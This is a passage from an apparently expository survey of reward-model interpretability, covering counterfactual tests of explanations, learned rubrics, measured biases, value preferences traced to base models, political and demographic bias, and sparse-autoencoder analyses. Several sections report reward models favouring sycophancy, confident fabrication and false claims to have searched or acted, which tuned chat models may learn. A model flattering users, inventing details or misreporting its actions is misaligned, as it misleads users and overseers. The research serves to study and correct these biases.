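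Some of these biases may never affect tuning because the reference model does not write the text they apply to, as with the preference for a kind reply over an abusive one. For example, none of the answers that Wang and colleagues sampled had triple spaces. Unsourced quotations appeared in 1.6% of the sampled answers to questions about made-up events, and false claims to have run a search appeared in 14.8%, so tuning could much more plausibly amplify these behaviors.

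### Testing an explanation in both directions

When asked why one answer scored higher than another, a language model will usually give an explanation that sounds reasonable. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such explanations are right. For each explanation, a language model adds the named feature to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes if the first answer's score rises and the second's falls.

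In one example, the question is why cattle can fly. The better answer scored 7.06 and the worse one 0.30, and the proposed explanation was that the better one answers directly before giving any context. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of the worse answer raised its score to 3.03, and removing the direct opening from the better answer lowered its score to 5.75. Both changes support the explanation, but they moved the scores by only 2.7 and 1.3 points, while the full gap is 6.8 points. Most of the gap must have other causes, one of which may be that the worse answer also contains the claim that cattle have wings.

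RewardExplainer is a language model that He and colleagues trained to write explanations that pass both tests. They first trained it to imitate GPT-4o's explanations. Then they tested its own explanations on 4,000 pairs of answers and used DPO to train it to favour those that passed over those that failed. The table shows how often explanations passed both tests on new pairs. The ranges cover three versions of RewardExplainer built on different language models. For the last column, GPT-4o picked three features for each pair from Jiang and colleagues' list of 15.

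| Reward model | RewardExplainer | GPT-4o | Features from a fixed list |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 | 44–48% | 36% | 21% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 38–41% | 35% | 23% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 43–45% | 38% | 19% |

Even among the best explanations, more than half failed at least one test. The tests are lenient, since any score change in the right direction counts as a success, however small. If edits moved scores up or down at random, 50% of explanations would pass each test and about 25% would pass both. GPT-4o's explanations did only slightly better than that.

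He and colleagues also tested whether a judge could use each explanation to identify the answer the reward model had scored higher. With RewardExplainer's explanations, the judge was right 82% to 92% of the time. So an explanation can correctly describe a difference between two answers, and even identify the higher-scoring one, without naming anything that affects the score. For example, if the higher-scoring answer is both better organised and more accurate, "it is better organised" identifies that answer even if the reward model responds only to accuracy.

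A plausible explanation of a score is only a hypothesis until someone has tested it. A failed test does not always prove the explanation wrong, since the rewrite may have changed something else that moved the score the other way. But the test requires only two rewrites and two new scores, so there is little reason to skip it. Reporting the size of each score change also helps distinguish a feature that accounts for most of the gap from one that barely matters.

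Explanations of many outputs, taken together, can help improve a reward model. From 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B, He and colleagues identified six features that seemed to raise the score without improving the answer, including padding, formal wording, repeating the user's details, and unsupported confidence percentages. They then created training pairs in which the worse answer had one of these features, and trained the reward model further on a mixture of these and ordinary pairs. Its accuracy on a test of resistance to such tricks rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Further training on the same amount of ordinary preference data alone raised it to 76.2%, so most of the gain did not depend on identifying the right features.

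### Written rubrics that reproduce a reward model's choices

Explaining one pair of answers reveals little about a reward model's preferences as a whole. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes ARGO, an OpenAI method meant to express those preferences as a rubric, which is a list of criteria with instructions for scoring. One language model writes the rubric, and a second, the judge, uses it to compare pairs of answers. Reinforcement learning trains the first model to write rubrics that bring the judge's predictions closer to the reward model's.

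The method produced a rubric for each of two OpenAI reward models. One model was trained on the preferences of people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users, and the other on those of experts who knew more about OpenAI's policies. The rubric for ordinary users ranked relevance and concrete results, such as code or lists, above accuracy, and it rewarded such results "even if minor inaccuracies" were present. It also favoured accepting the user's premise and using a confident, affirming tone. The rubric for experts favoured direct answers and short refusals. It penalised invented details, long menus of options and false claims to have done something, such as sending an email.

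The two groups saw different prompts and answers, which may explain part of the difference between the rubrics. Still, the preferences in the first rubric could encourage a chat model to flatter users and make things up, and Sodhi and colleagues note the resemblance to GPT-4o's flattery. In another test, they used a reward model trained on people's judgments of how web pages look. The rubric put content and layout above whether the page worked, and the reward model did prefer an attractive page with broken buttons to a plainer one.

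For the reward model of ordinary users, the best rubrics reached about 76% accuracy on pairs not used in training. Rubrics trained directly on the users' choices reached only 64%, probably because the reward model smooths out some inconsistency in individual choices. Guessing would give 50%, so a good rubric accounts for much of the reward model's behavior but leaves about a quarter of the comparisons unexplained.

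A rubric may make correct predictions for the wrong reasons. If confident answers also tend to contain more code, for example, the rubric could attribute higher scores to confidence when the code caused them. Each criterion is specific enough to test with counterfactual rewrites, which would show whether the criterion itself affects the score.

The rubrics are most useful where outsiders cannot access the reward model. They are a rare public description of what a leading company's own reward models favour. But a single rubric covers all kinds of request, and Sodhi and colleagues acknowledge that this may be too coarse when different tasks need different standards.

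### Biases measured in current reward models

*One Bias After Another* compares five public reward models on several known weaknesses. Three are from Skywork's V2 series, one is from Ai2, and the last is OpenAssistant's DeBERTa model.

**Length.** The test used school mathematics problems with three answers each: a correct one of about 170 words, an incorrect one of about 180, and a padded version of the correct one of nearly 480. Padding the correct answer should not change how often it scores above the incorrect one. The DeBERTa model picked the correct answer no more often than chance at normal length, but strongly favoured it when it was padded. Several newer models were biased against length and sometimes scored the short incorrect answer above the padded correct one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected.

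Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave padded answers lower scores in the controlled test, but a simple correlation would not have shown this. On the varied answers in RewardBench 2, the model's scores tended to rise with length, with a rank correlation of 0.27, probably because longer answers in that benchmark are often better. For the DeBERTa model, the correlation was 0.61. The controlled test also has a weakness, because a single rewrite produced the padded answers and may have changed more than their length.

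**Agreement with the user.** In this test, the user's message suggests an answer to a factual question. The results cover only questions that the reward model got right without a suggestion, so the suggested answer should score highest whenever it is right and never when it is wrong. The table also includes a confidence test, which first checks whether the reward model gives the correct answer to each question the highest score. The test then labels the correct answer with "low", "medium" or "high" confidence and checks which label scores best. A good reward model would favour high confidence on the questions it gets right and lower confidence on those it gets wrong, giving a correlation near 1.

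| Reward model | Followed a wrong suggestion | Followed a right suggestion | Correlation of confidence with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 8B | 24% | 96% | 0.18 |
| Skywork V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 31% | 89% | 0.35 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 43% | 84% | 0.07 |
| Ai2, Llama 3.1 8B | 58% | 99.6% | 0.27 |
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 63% | 60% | 0.00 |

Every model gave up correct answers to agree with the user, and some did so more than half the time. The Ai2 model followed almost all correct suggestions, but also most incorrect ones. The DeBERTa model followed correct and incorrect suggestions about equally often. Two models of similar size with high benchmark scores can therefore differ by a factor of more than two on sycophancy, and a researcher trying to explain a chat model's flattery could reach different conclusions depending on which one they used.

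**Overconfidence.** All five reward models scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated plainly than when it began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". When only the correct answer had this hedge, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. Tuning on such scores would reward a chat model for sounding certain whether or not it is right.

Moving the correct option within a multi-option answer changed the results for every reward model, by between 2% and 28%, although its position should not matter. The DeBERTa model was strongly biased towards the last option, and each of the newer models was biased towards at least one position.

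**Style of a particular language model.** The last test, mentioned earlier, compares scores with how predictable a response is to one language model relative to others. It covers 4,800 responses to real user requests and ten language models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The average strength of the correlation was about 0.1, but for individual language models it reached 0.2 to 0.4, in either direction. At those levels, relative predictability accounts for 4% to 16% of the variation in how a reward model ranks responses (the square of the correlation). Some of that may reflect quality, since the test did not hold the content of the responses constant.

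This last bias complicates comparisons between a tuned model and another chat model, because part of the reward gap may come from familiar phrasing. The paraphrasing check suggested earlier for single pairs also helps here, provided the same language model paraphrases both sets of answers.

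## Which values do reward models favour, and where do those preferences come from?

The tests so far score existing responses. For one-word answers, a researcher can score every possible response, as Christian and Kirk did in their comparison of ten public reward models. Later work traced part of the disagreement between such models to the base model, the language model that developers turn into a reward model.

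### Scoring every possible one-word answer

Christian and Kirk gave each reward model the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", had it score every token in its vocabulary as a response, and sorted the tokens by score. Reward models built on Meta's Llama 3 have about 128,000 tokens, and those built on Google's Gemma 2 have about 256,000. These include whole words, word fragments, emoji and pieces of computer code. Because the search covers every token, it cannot miss a high-scoring one-token response, however odd.

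Nine of the ten reward models came from the top twenty on RewardBench, and the tenth was the best 2-billion-parameter model. The table shows some of the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers for two models that the same developer trained on the same preference data.

| Reward model | Among the highest | Among the lowest |
|---|---|---|
| GRM, Gemma 2 2B | "LOVE" (4.6), "felicity" (4.5), "sonder" (4.2), "wonder" (4.1) | "Hitler" (−9.6), "murderers" (−9.5), slurs |
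| GRM, Llama 3.2 3B | "freedom" (3.4), "LOVE" (3.3), "LIFE" (3.2), "imagination" (2.8) | ".assertFalse" (−11.4), "homosexuals" (−11.3) |

A writer coined the word "sonder" in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. A researcher is unlikely to think of testing this word.

The lowest-ranked answers differ even more than the highest-ranked ones. The Gemma-based model ranks words for violence and abuse lowest, while the Llama-based one mostly ranks fragments of code lowest. Christian and Kirk suspect that the first pattern comes from training for harmlessness and the second from training for helpfulness. They could not check this because developers document their training data poorly.

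Christian and Kirk also asked Google's tuned Gemma models the same question and ranked the tokens by probability. Common openings such as "The" and "A" ranked high on many of the lists, because a language model's probabilities also reflect how sentences usually start. They concede that a different prompt might have produced cleaner lists. Refusal training and the KL penalty also shape a tuned model's probabilities, which makes them a less direct record of what the reward favoured than a reward model's scores.

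### Reversing the question

Christian and Kirk found that many tokens, such as code fragments, score badly as answers both to "What, in one word, is the worst thing ever?" and to the original question, which asks for the greatest thing ever. A few tokens, including "sonder", "depends" and "impossible", score well on both. If a reward model had a single scale from good to bad, the best answers to one question would be the worst answers to the other. "Depends" and "impossible" avoid the question, and a chat model tuned on such scores could learn to avoid it too.

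The wording of the question also changes which distinctions affect the score most. Christian and Kirk measured how steeply scores change with a word's sentiment, using published lists that rate words as positive or negative. For the question about the greatest thing, eight of the ten reward models distinguished more sharply between degrees of positivity than between degrees of negativity. For the question about the worst thing, the average pattern reversed, though only five of the ten models showed the reversal individually.

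People show a similar effect depending on whether they are choosing options to keep or options to reject. Christian and Kirk suggest that asking labelers to pick the better response, rather than the worse one, may leave reward models less sensitive to differences among bad responses. Developers who want to prevent harm need that sensitivity most.

### Common words and identity groups

Reward models also tended to score common words higher. In answers to the "greatest" question, this tendency was statistically significant in eight of the ten models. Common words are often positive, and when Christian and Kirk accounted for sentiment, the number fell to five. For the "worst" question, the same adjustment raised it from seven to eight. They suggest that this preference comes from the base model, which learned to predict common words. It might contribute to the bland wording of many chat models,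 but the study did not test this by tuning a model.

The low scores for words naming groups of people are more troubling. "Blacks" was among the lowest-scoring answers for the small Gemma-based model, and "homosexuals" was among the lowest for the Llama-based one. These scores could just mean that a group of people is an odd answer to the question, so comparing them with human judgments is useful.

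Christian and Kirk took a human ranking from EloEverything, a website where visitors repeatedly choose which of two things they rank higher. Its 12,515 users had made about 1.8 million comparisons of some 7,500 people, things and ideas. The reward models scored each of these items as an answer to a slightly reworded version of the site's question.

| Item | Rank among people | Average rank among reward models |
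|---|---|---|
| Universe | 1 | 320 |
| Human sexual activity | 45 | 5,913 |
| Technology | 47.5 | 633.5 |
| Black people | about 200 | 6,591 |

The likely explanation is that names of groups appear often in the rejected responses in harmlessness data, because people write hateful things about those groups. A reward model can then learn to penalise the name itself. Researchers have documented the same fault in hate-speech detectors, which flag harmless sentences that mention Muslims or mosques. A chat model tuned on such scores might avoid naming a group even when naming it would be useful.

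The website's visitors are not a representative sample, and they saw pictures that the reward models did not. Still, the reward models also disagreed with each other. Kendall's τ runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. It averaged 0.29 between a reward model and the human ranking, and 0.55 between two reward models. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.55 means that two reward models order a random pair of items the same way about 78% of the time.

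### Llama, Gemma and the base model's influence

Christian and Kirk compared the token rankings of every pair of reward models to find out what makes two models agree. They checked whether the two shared a base model or a developer, and how close they were in size and RewardBench rank. The base model alone accounted for about 27% of the variance in how much the rankings differed.

The 27% does not isolate the effect of the base model, though it was a good reason to look for one. When Christian and Kirk put all four factors into one regression, RewardBench rank accounted for almost everything that the others had explained. The best combination used rank and base model, with weights of 0.69 and 0.05, and explained 80% of the variance. The factors are hard to separate with only ten reward models. For example, the three highest-ranked models were all built on the largest Gemma.

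Psychologists often divide human concerns into agency, which covers individual goals (freedom, success, ability), and communion, which covers relationships (love, family, friendship). In a follow-up, Christian and colleagues compared how ten leading reward models rank words from each category, using lists that experts had compiled and validated. The models ranked the words as answers to 54 questions, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst, with small variations such as "of all time" or "in the world".

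On the positive questions, the Llama-based reward models ranked words of agency higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and the Gemma-based ones ranked words of communion higher. Both differences reversed on the negative questions, so the Llama-based models were not simply giving words like "success" a higher score whatever the question.

The effect size, Cohen's d, was 0.40 to 0.43. This is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the results. If the results followed a bell curve, a d of 0.4 would mean that a random result from the higher group beats one from the lower group about 61% of the time. The two families therefore overlap a lot. The contrast is clearer at the top of the rankings, which should matter most for tuning. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, the Gemma-based models had an average of five words of communion (such as "love") and none of agency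 (such as "freedom"). The Llama-based models also favoured communion, but less strongly, with an average of 3.7 words of communion and 2.3 of agency.

Christian and colleagues also used a dictionary of moral terms. On positive questions, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference in care clearly reversed on negative questions. The differences in authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction, so they may partly reflect a preference for the words themselves.

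### Finding the difference in the base models

If reward models inherit these preferences, the language models they are built on should show them too. Christian and colleagues looked at the probabilities that small Llama and Gemma models assign to the same words and found the same split between agency and communion. The split appeared in both the instruction-tuned and pretrained versions, so it existed before any reward model was trained.

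They then looked for the words that separate the two families most, without deciding in advance to look at agency or communion. Call the probability of a token p under Gemma and q under Llama. The natural measure is log q − log p, which is the implicit reward for turning Gemma into Llama, up to a constant and a scale. As noted earlier, this ratio is most extreme for tokens that neither model would ever write, so the researchers multiply it by the average of the two probabilities:

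weighted log-ratio = ½(p + q)(log q − log p)

The table shows the effect with invented probabilities.

| Token | p (Gemma) | q (Llama) | log q − log p | Weighted log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Freedom" | 0.02 | 0.30 | 2.71 | 0.43 |
| "Love" | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.10 | −0.44 |
| A stray piece of code | 0.000000000001 | 0.00000001 | 9.21 | 0.00000005 |

The raw ratio ranks the code as the most important difference between the models, although Llama would write it once in a hundred million answers. The weighted version scores it at practically zero. Swapping the two models changes only the sign of the weighted score. However, this score is no longer a true implicit reward, because it measures how much a difference shows up in what the models write.

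To check the measure, Christian and colleagues trained a small Gemma model to answer such questions with one of ten words related to authority, including "duty" and "obedience", and compared it with the original. Unlike the raw ratio, the weighted log-ratio ranked all ten words highest. This was an easy test in one respect, because the trained model answered with almost nothing else, and a subtler change in values would be harder to find.

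Applied to a small Llama and a small Gemma model, the measure ranked "Freedom" as the answer most typical of Llama. "Love" was the most typical of Gemma, apart from the asterisks that mark bold text. Llama's second most typical token was "That", presumably the start of a sentence, so the measure also reflects how a model tends to begin its answers.

Christian and colleagues repeated the comparison for 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model, using models from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21, and the gap generally grew with the size of the models. The result is therefore unlikely to be specific to one small model, but the 21 pairings are not independent confirmations, because the models belong to two families and every comparison used the same question.

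### How much preference data wears the difference down

Public reward models differ in many ways at once, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own. They started from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 2 billion, and kept the data and every training setting the same. They repeated the exhaustive search on copies of each model saved during training.

With Skywork's collection of about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed as training continued. The Gemma-based model's scores rose for words such as "choice" and fell for "neighbors", while the Llama-based model's scores rose for "families" and fell for "accuracy". But the rankings settled about a third of the way through training, and the gap never closed.

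Christian and colleagues also trained on between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from another collection, Unified Feedback. The gap was smaller with more pairs, and the choice of collection made little difference. They estimate that it takes roughly 100,000 pairs or more to overcome the difference between Llama and Gemma.

That threshold should not be treated as a general rule. The study's reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based ones, and their gap from the Llama-based ones persisted after 106,000 pairs. The two public GRM models in the first table still showed a striking gap after more than 630,000 pairs. Their developer used a method designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text, which may also preserve its preferences.

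In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in tuned models. They used stories in which, for example, somebody has baked a bad cake and asks an expert for an opinion. The language model chooses among eight replies, such as calling the cake terrible or saying it was "not amazing". From many such choices, they estimated how much weight a model puts on being informative, on being kind, and on being seen to balance the two.

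Researchers tuned Qwen and Llama models with two preference datasets and two methods, DPO and reinforcement learning with ArmoRM as the reward model. The weights changed most in the first quarter of preference training. The base model and its pretraining data seemed to affect the result more than the choice of dataset or method did.

If a Llama-based chat model keeps praising freedom and a Llama-based reward model gives freedom a high score, both may have inherited the preference from Llama. This is another reason to check the reference model before attributing the chat model's preference to the reward.

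### Do the preferences hold for longer answers?

People rarely ask a chat model for a one-word answer, and a reward model can favour the word "freedom" without favouring answers that respect the user's freedom. Christian and Kirk acknowledge this limit. Searching all longer answers is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 16 billion two-token answers.

Instead, they adapted Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a method other researchers had developed to find text that bypasses a chat model's safety training. It starts from an arbitrary string and repeatedly swaps tokens, using the reward model's gradients to estimate which swaps would raise or lower the score most. It finds strings with very high or very low scores, but not necessarily the highest or lowest.

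As before, strings of code scored very low for both the greatest and the worst thing, and answers that called the question subjective scored well for both. "Jews" appeared in some of the lowest-scoring strings for both questions, which suggests that the reward model penalises the word regardless of the question. However, the high-scoring strings are barely coherent. One of the best includes "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!"

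Christian and colleagues cite these searches as preliminary evidence that the one-word results extend to longer answers. The evidence is weak for the split between agency and communion, because the only reward model that Christian and Kirk name in describing the searches is the small Gemma-based one. The results therefore cannot show whether Llama-based and Gemma-based models differ on longer text. A direct test would use ordinary paragraphs and counterfactual rewrites, such as two versions of a piece of career advice, one stressing independence and the other family.

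### Opinions and political leanings

Researchers can also examine values with survey questions, which have answers longer than a word and come with a record of what real people said. Elle (2025) tested seven reward models in *Reward Model Perspectives*. Three were from OpenAssistant: two Pythia models, with 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, and a smaller version of the DeBERTa model.

Some of the questions came from OpinionQA, a set of 493 questions from American opinion surveys. The reward model scores each possible answer, and the exponential formula used in the Bradley-Terry model turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. Elle then measured how closely these shares matched the shares of people surveyed who chose each answer, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

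On PRISM, a second dataset of people's views and conversations with chatbots, the match with all participants combined ranged from 0.930 for OpenAssistant's larger Pythia model to 0.732 for Beaver, a reward model from Peking University. These figures are hard to interpret because the shares, like the predicted preferences discussed earlier, depend on each reward model's scale. A reward model with small gaps between its scores may match a divided public just because it spreads its shares evenly.

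The order of the groups was more consistent. Elle ranked 60 demographic groups by how well each reward model matched them, and the rankings from different models had an average correlation of 0.67. The correlation was highest for income (0.91) and political party (0.83), and close to zero for US citizenship (0.05). The models best matched people from the American South with less formal education, and matched groups with more extreme political views less well. Scale may affect this result too, since evenly spread shares will be closer to those of a group that disagrees internally than to those of a group with firm shared views.

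Telling the reward model to answer as a member of a particular group had very little effect and did not reliably bring its scores closer to that group's opinions. Elle collected most of the data in 2024, so newer reward models may behave differently.

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested reward models' political preferences most directly, in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 13,855 pairs of statements, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic and in a similar style, then scored them with three public reward models, including OpenAssistant's widely used DeBERTa model. All three gave left-leaning statements higher scores on average. The lean was stronger in the larger models, though these also had different training data.

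Political preference varied a great deal by topic. Adding the regression's overall effect to the effect for each topic gives an estimated score for right-leaning statements that is about 1.4 points lower than for left-leaning ones on climate change, but about 0.1 points higher on taxation. Describing the preference simply as "left-leaning" would therefore be wrong for taxation.

Fulay and colleagues then asked whether the political lean to the left comes from the subjective preferences in ordinary training data. They trained new reward models from Pythia models of three sizes, using only pairs of true and false answers. The four datasets covered science questions, facts from Wikipedia, common misconceptions and simple everyday facts. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset, the reward model still preferred left-leaning statements.

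The experiment doesn't establish that the truth leans left. Fulay and colleagues removed the few political examples they found. They also trained a simple model that uses only short runs of words, to test whether the false answers shared a style with right-leaning statements. Style could explain the result for the everyday facts but not for the other three datasets, and they did not determine the cause.

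All 12 reward models started from Pythia, so the base model is an obvious possible source of their political lean. Fulay and colleagues cite some evidence against this, from earlier work in which language models leaned further right before tuning than after it. Repeating the experiment with other base models, and measuring each one's lean before training, would help show whether the lean comes from the base model.

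### Preferences that depend on who is asking

A reward model may also score the same answer differently depending on who seems to be asking or answering. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) describes a test that puts "I am a woman." or "I am a man." in front of otherwise identical responses and checks whether the preference shifts. Real responses rarely start this way, so the test can reveal a sensitivity without showing that it affected tuning.

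Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in the race or gender of a person mentioned. A Skywork reward model gave the same full-length answer a higher score when the prompt described a white or male person.

The increase was larger for responses that the language model had originally written for the white and male prompts, so it changed the gaps between responses, which affect training. An equal increase for every response to a prompt, like the offsets discussed earlier, would leave those gaps unchanged and should be harmless in training. Demir and colleagues also found that ordinary reinforcement learning improved answers overall but widened the differences in quality between groups.

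One step in their remedy is useful for explaining outputs. To compare a model's answer about a woman with its answer about a man, they swap the gendered words in the second answer and score both under the woman's prompt. Any offset for that prompt then cancels, and the remaining gap in scores comes from the answers. They repeat the comparison under the man's prompt because the reward model might judge the same two answers differently.

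## What happens inside a reward model when it scores an output?

The tests so far change a text and record how its score changes. With a public reward model, a researcher can also read and directly change the network's activations, which are the numbers it computes on the way to the score. This helps show which features of a text the reward model detects and which of them affect the score. It does not show what the tuned model contains, because the tuned model is a different network.

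### The reward head

The last layer of a reward model, called the reward head, turns the network's final internal state h into the score r = w·h + b, as described earlier. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, h is a list of 4,096 numbers, each with its own weight in w. For two responses to the same prompt, b cancels:

reward gap = w · (h₁ − h₂)

This makes it easy to calculate how much a change in h moves the score. Suppose h has only three numbers, weighted 2, −1 and 0, and opening a response with a compliment raises them by 1, 0.5 and 3. The score rises by 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 3 = 1.5 points. The third number changes most but doesn't affect the score, because its weight is zero. A reward model can therefore contain information about a response without using it in the score.

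The *reward-lens* library applies this calculation throughout the network, measuring the effect of internal states along w. Most tools for studying language models measure how an internal state affects the probability of each possible next token, so they don't suit a model that outputs one number. Each layer adds to a running total that ends up as h, so multiplying each layer's addition by w roughly divides the score among the layers. The library's developers tried it on ArmoRM and an older Skywork reward model, with about 695 RewardBench pairs for each.

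This calculation covers only a layer's direct effect. An early layer may also change what later layers compute, and a researcher has to alter the early activations and rerun the rest of the network to measure that.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A single number in h rarely has a clear meaning. Networks seem to represent more features than they have numbers by giving each feature its own direction (a pattern of increases and decreases across many numbers) and letting the directions overlap slightly. Researchers call this superposition. It works because any one text contains only a few of the possible features.

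A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to recover these directions. A common version works as follows:

1. Run the reward model on a large amount of text and save the activations x from one layer.
2. Compute a strength for each of many candidate features, keep the K largest and set the rest to zero: z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre)).
3. Rebuild the activations from the features that remain: x̂ = b_pre + z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + …, where fᵢ is the direction of feature i.
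4. Adjust W_enc, b_pre and the directions to make the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² as small as possible.
5. Read the texts on which a feature is strongest, or have a language model read them, and give the feature a name.

If the autoencoder is trained on the final state h, the score splits into contributions from the features:

r ≈ constant + z₁(w·f₁) + z₂(w·f₂) + …

A feature with a strength of 4 and a w·f of 0.3 adds 1.2 points to the score. The sum of the features' contributions only approximates the score because the autoencoder never rebuilds h perfectly, and whatever it misses may also affect the score.

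In earlier layers, the best way to measure a feature's effect is to remove it by subtracting zᵢfᵢ from the activations, run the remaining layers as usual, and see how much the score changes.

### What one early reward model rewarded and punished

Riggs and Brinkmann (2024), in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, trained sparse autoencoders, with about 32,000 features each, on six layers of a public reward model with about 7 billion parameters. The reward model was based on GPT-J, an early open language model, and trained on Anthropic's HH data. They studied the 2,000 HH pairs with the largest reward gaps.

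Removing 32,000 features one at a time would take too long, so attribution patching was first used to estimate the effect of every feature at once from the network's gradients. The 300 most promising features were then removed one by one to measure the real change in score. This was about 100 times faster than testing them all individually.

| What the feature responds to | Effect on score | What happened in tests |
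|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | Lowers it | Removing the feature raised one response from 4.79 to 6.02 |
| Web addresses | Lowers it | Answers with made-up addresses scored below an unrelated fact about Paris |
| Repeated text | Lowers it | Removing two features closed most of the gap with unrepeated text |
| "No problem!" after "Thank you" | Raises it | Adding both phrases to a correct answer raised its score |
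| Saying that the user is right | Raises it | Removing three features undid part of the gain |

Riggs and Brinkmann also checked whether the effect of the repeated-text features was specific to repetition. Across five questions, removing these features had the largest effect on exact repeats, a small effect on paraphrased repeats, and no effect on responses without repetition.

The training data explains some of these preferences. A reader of the post counted HH pairs in which only one response contained "https://". That response was rejected in 940 pairs and preferred in 199. For "I don't know", the counts were 230 and 165. The reward model seems to have turned a tendency in the data into a general penalty on web addresses, including useful ones.

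Removing features rarely eliminated the whole score difference. Even with the five strongest web-address features removed, responses with addresses still scored lower. Features for film titles and famous people affected scores in the data, but Riggs could not use them to write prompts that changed the score as expected. The test prompts were all under 100 tokens, and the autoencoders for later layers were harder to interpret.

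Another reader asked whether just looking at high-scoring answers would have revealed the same preferences. It probably would have revealed some of them, but Riggs pointed out that features can also expose a flawed rewrite. For example, someone who shortens a response to test for length bias might also delete the final full stop, which would show up as a change in the punctuation features.

### Features linked to safety

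Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, looked for features that matter to safety. They trained reward models from the 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 on about 102,000 safety-related preference pairs. They then trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on activations from three-quarters of the way through each network.

For each feature, they added up its strength over all preferred responses (h⁺) and over all rejected ones (h⁻), and calculated

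s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C)

where C is a constant that stops rare features from getting extreme values. GPT-4o rated how relevant the top features were to safety, and the researchers kept the 32 that got the highest rating. On a sample of 500 features, GPT-4o gave the same rating as human annotators more than 80% of the time.

To test the features, Shi and colleagues used them to find the training pairs from which a reward model should learn the most about safety. They reversed the labels on 5% of the pairs, trained a new reward model, and measured its accuracy on RewardBench. The table shows the results for the 1-billion-parameter model.

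| How they chose the pairs to reverse | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| None reversed | 92.3% | 89.4% |
| At random | 92.8% | 84.1% |
| By reward gap | 77.7% | 57.5% |
| By safety features | 71.8% | 91.3% |

Choosing pairs by their safety features damaged safety the most and did not damage chat, while choosing them by reward gap damaged both. The features also helped find bad data. Removing the 4% of pairs with the lowest safety scores raised safety accuracy from 92.3% to 94.2%, compared with 93.0% when the same number of pairs was removed at random.

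This is good evidence that the features identify the pairs from which a reward model learns safety, but weaker evidence that any one feature raises or lowers a score. Testing that would require removing the feature from a trained reward model.

The top-ranked feature also shows that a feature's name can mislead readers about the direction of its effect. GPT-4o described it as content that engages in or promotes harmful or discriminatory material, but its s is 0.59, which means it was at least 3.8 times as strong in the preferred responses as in the rejected ones. Perhaps it responds to any explicit mention of harm, which a good refusal often contains.

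### A reward model built from features

An autoencoder trained on a finished reward model leaves part of the score unexplained. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, avoided this by making the features part of the reward model, which they call SARM. They trained an autoencoder on activations from the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, discarded all the later layers, and attached the reward head directly to the features:

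r = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + …

The score is now exactly the sum of the features' contributions. In the version based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama, at most 192 of 65,536 features can be active at once, so a researcher can list everything that contributed to a score. After the reward model was trained on Skywork's preference pairs, GPT-4o named its features from the texts that activated them.

| Feature, as GPT-4o named it | Weight |
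|---|---|
| Calculations and programming | +0.000801 |
| Ethical considerations | +0.000706 |
| Derogatory and offensive content | −0.000828 |
| Harmful actions and advice | −0.000877 |

The features' signs are as one would hope, but their names are imprecise. One of the texts that activated the "ethical considerations" feature was an ordinary closing line inviting the user to ask further questions. If a chat model tuned on these scores kept adding such lines, this feature would be a plausible cause, though no one would guess that from its name.

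To test whether changing the weights can control the score, Zhang and colleagues multiplied the weight of one safety feature by a constant. Scores for good responses to safety prompts rose clearly, while the distribution of all other scores hardly changed. Changing the weight must affect every response in which the feature is active, so this result shows that the feature is active mainly in good responses to safety prompts, as it should be.

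SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, below the best Skywork model's 84.1 but above the models Zhang and colleagues compared it with, so its readable structure did not make it a poor reward model. When they replaced the trained autoencoder with a random layer of the same size, the score fell to 68.4. SARM's drawback for explaining outputs is that it shows only how SARM itself scores, so it would explain a chat model tuned with SARM but not one tuned with an ordinary reward model.

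### What a probe can find

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of a text from a network's activations, while the network stays fixed. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about that property. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces MRMBench, a benchmark built from probes for six properties: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Each probe takes h as its input, the same list of numbers that the reward head uses.

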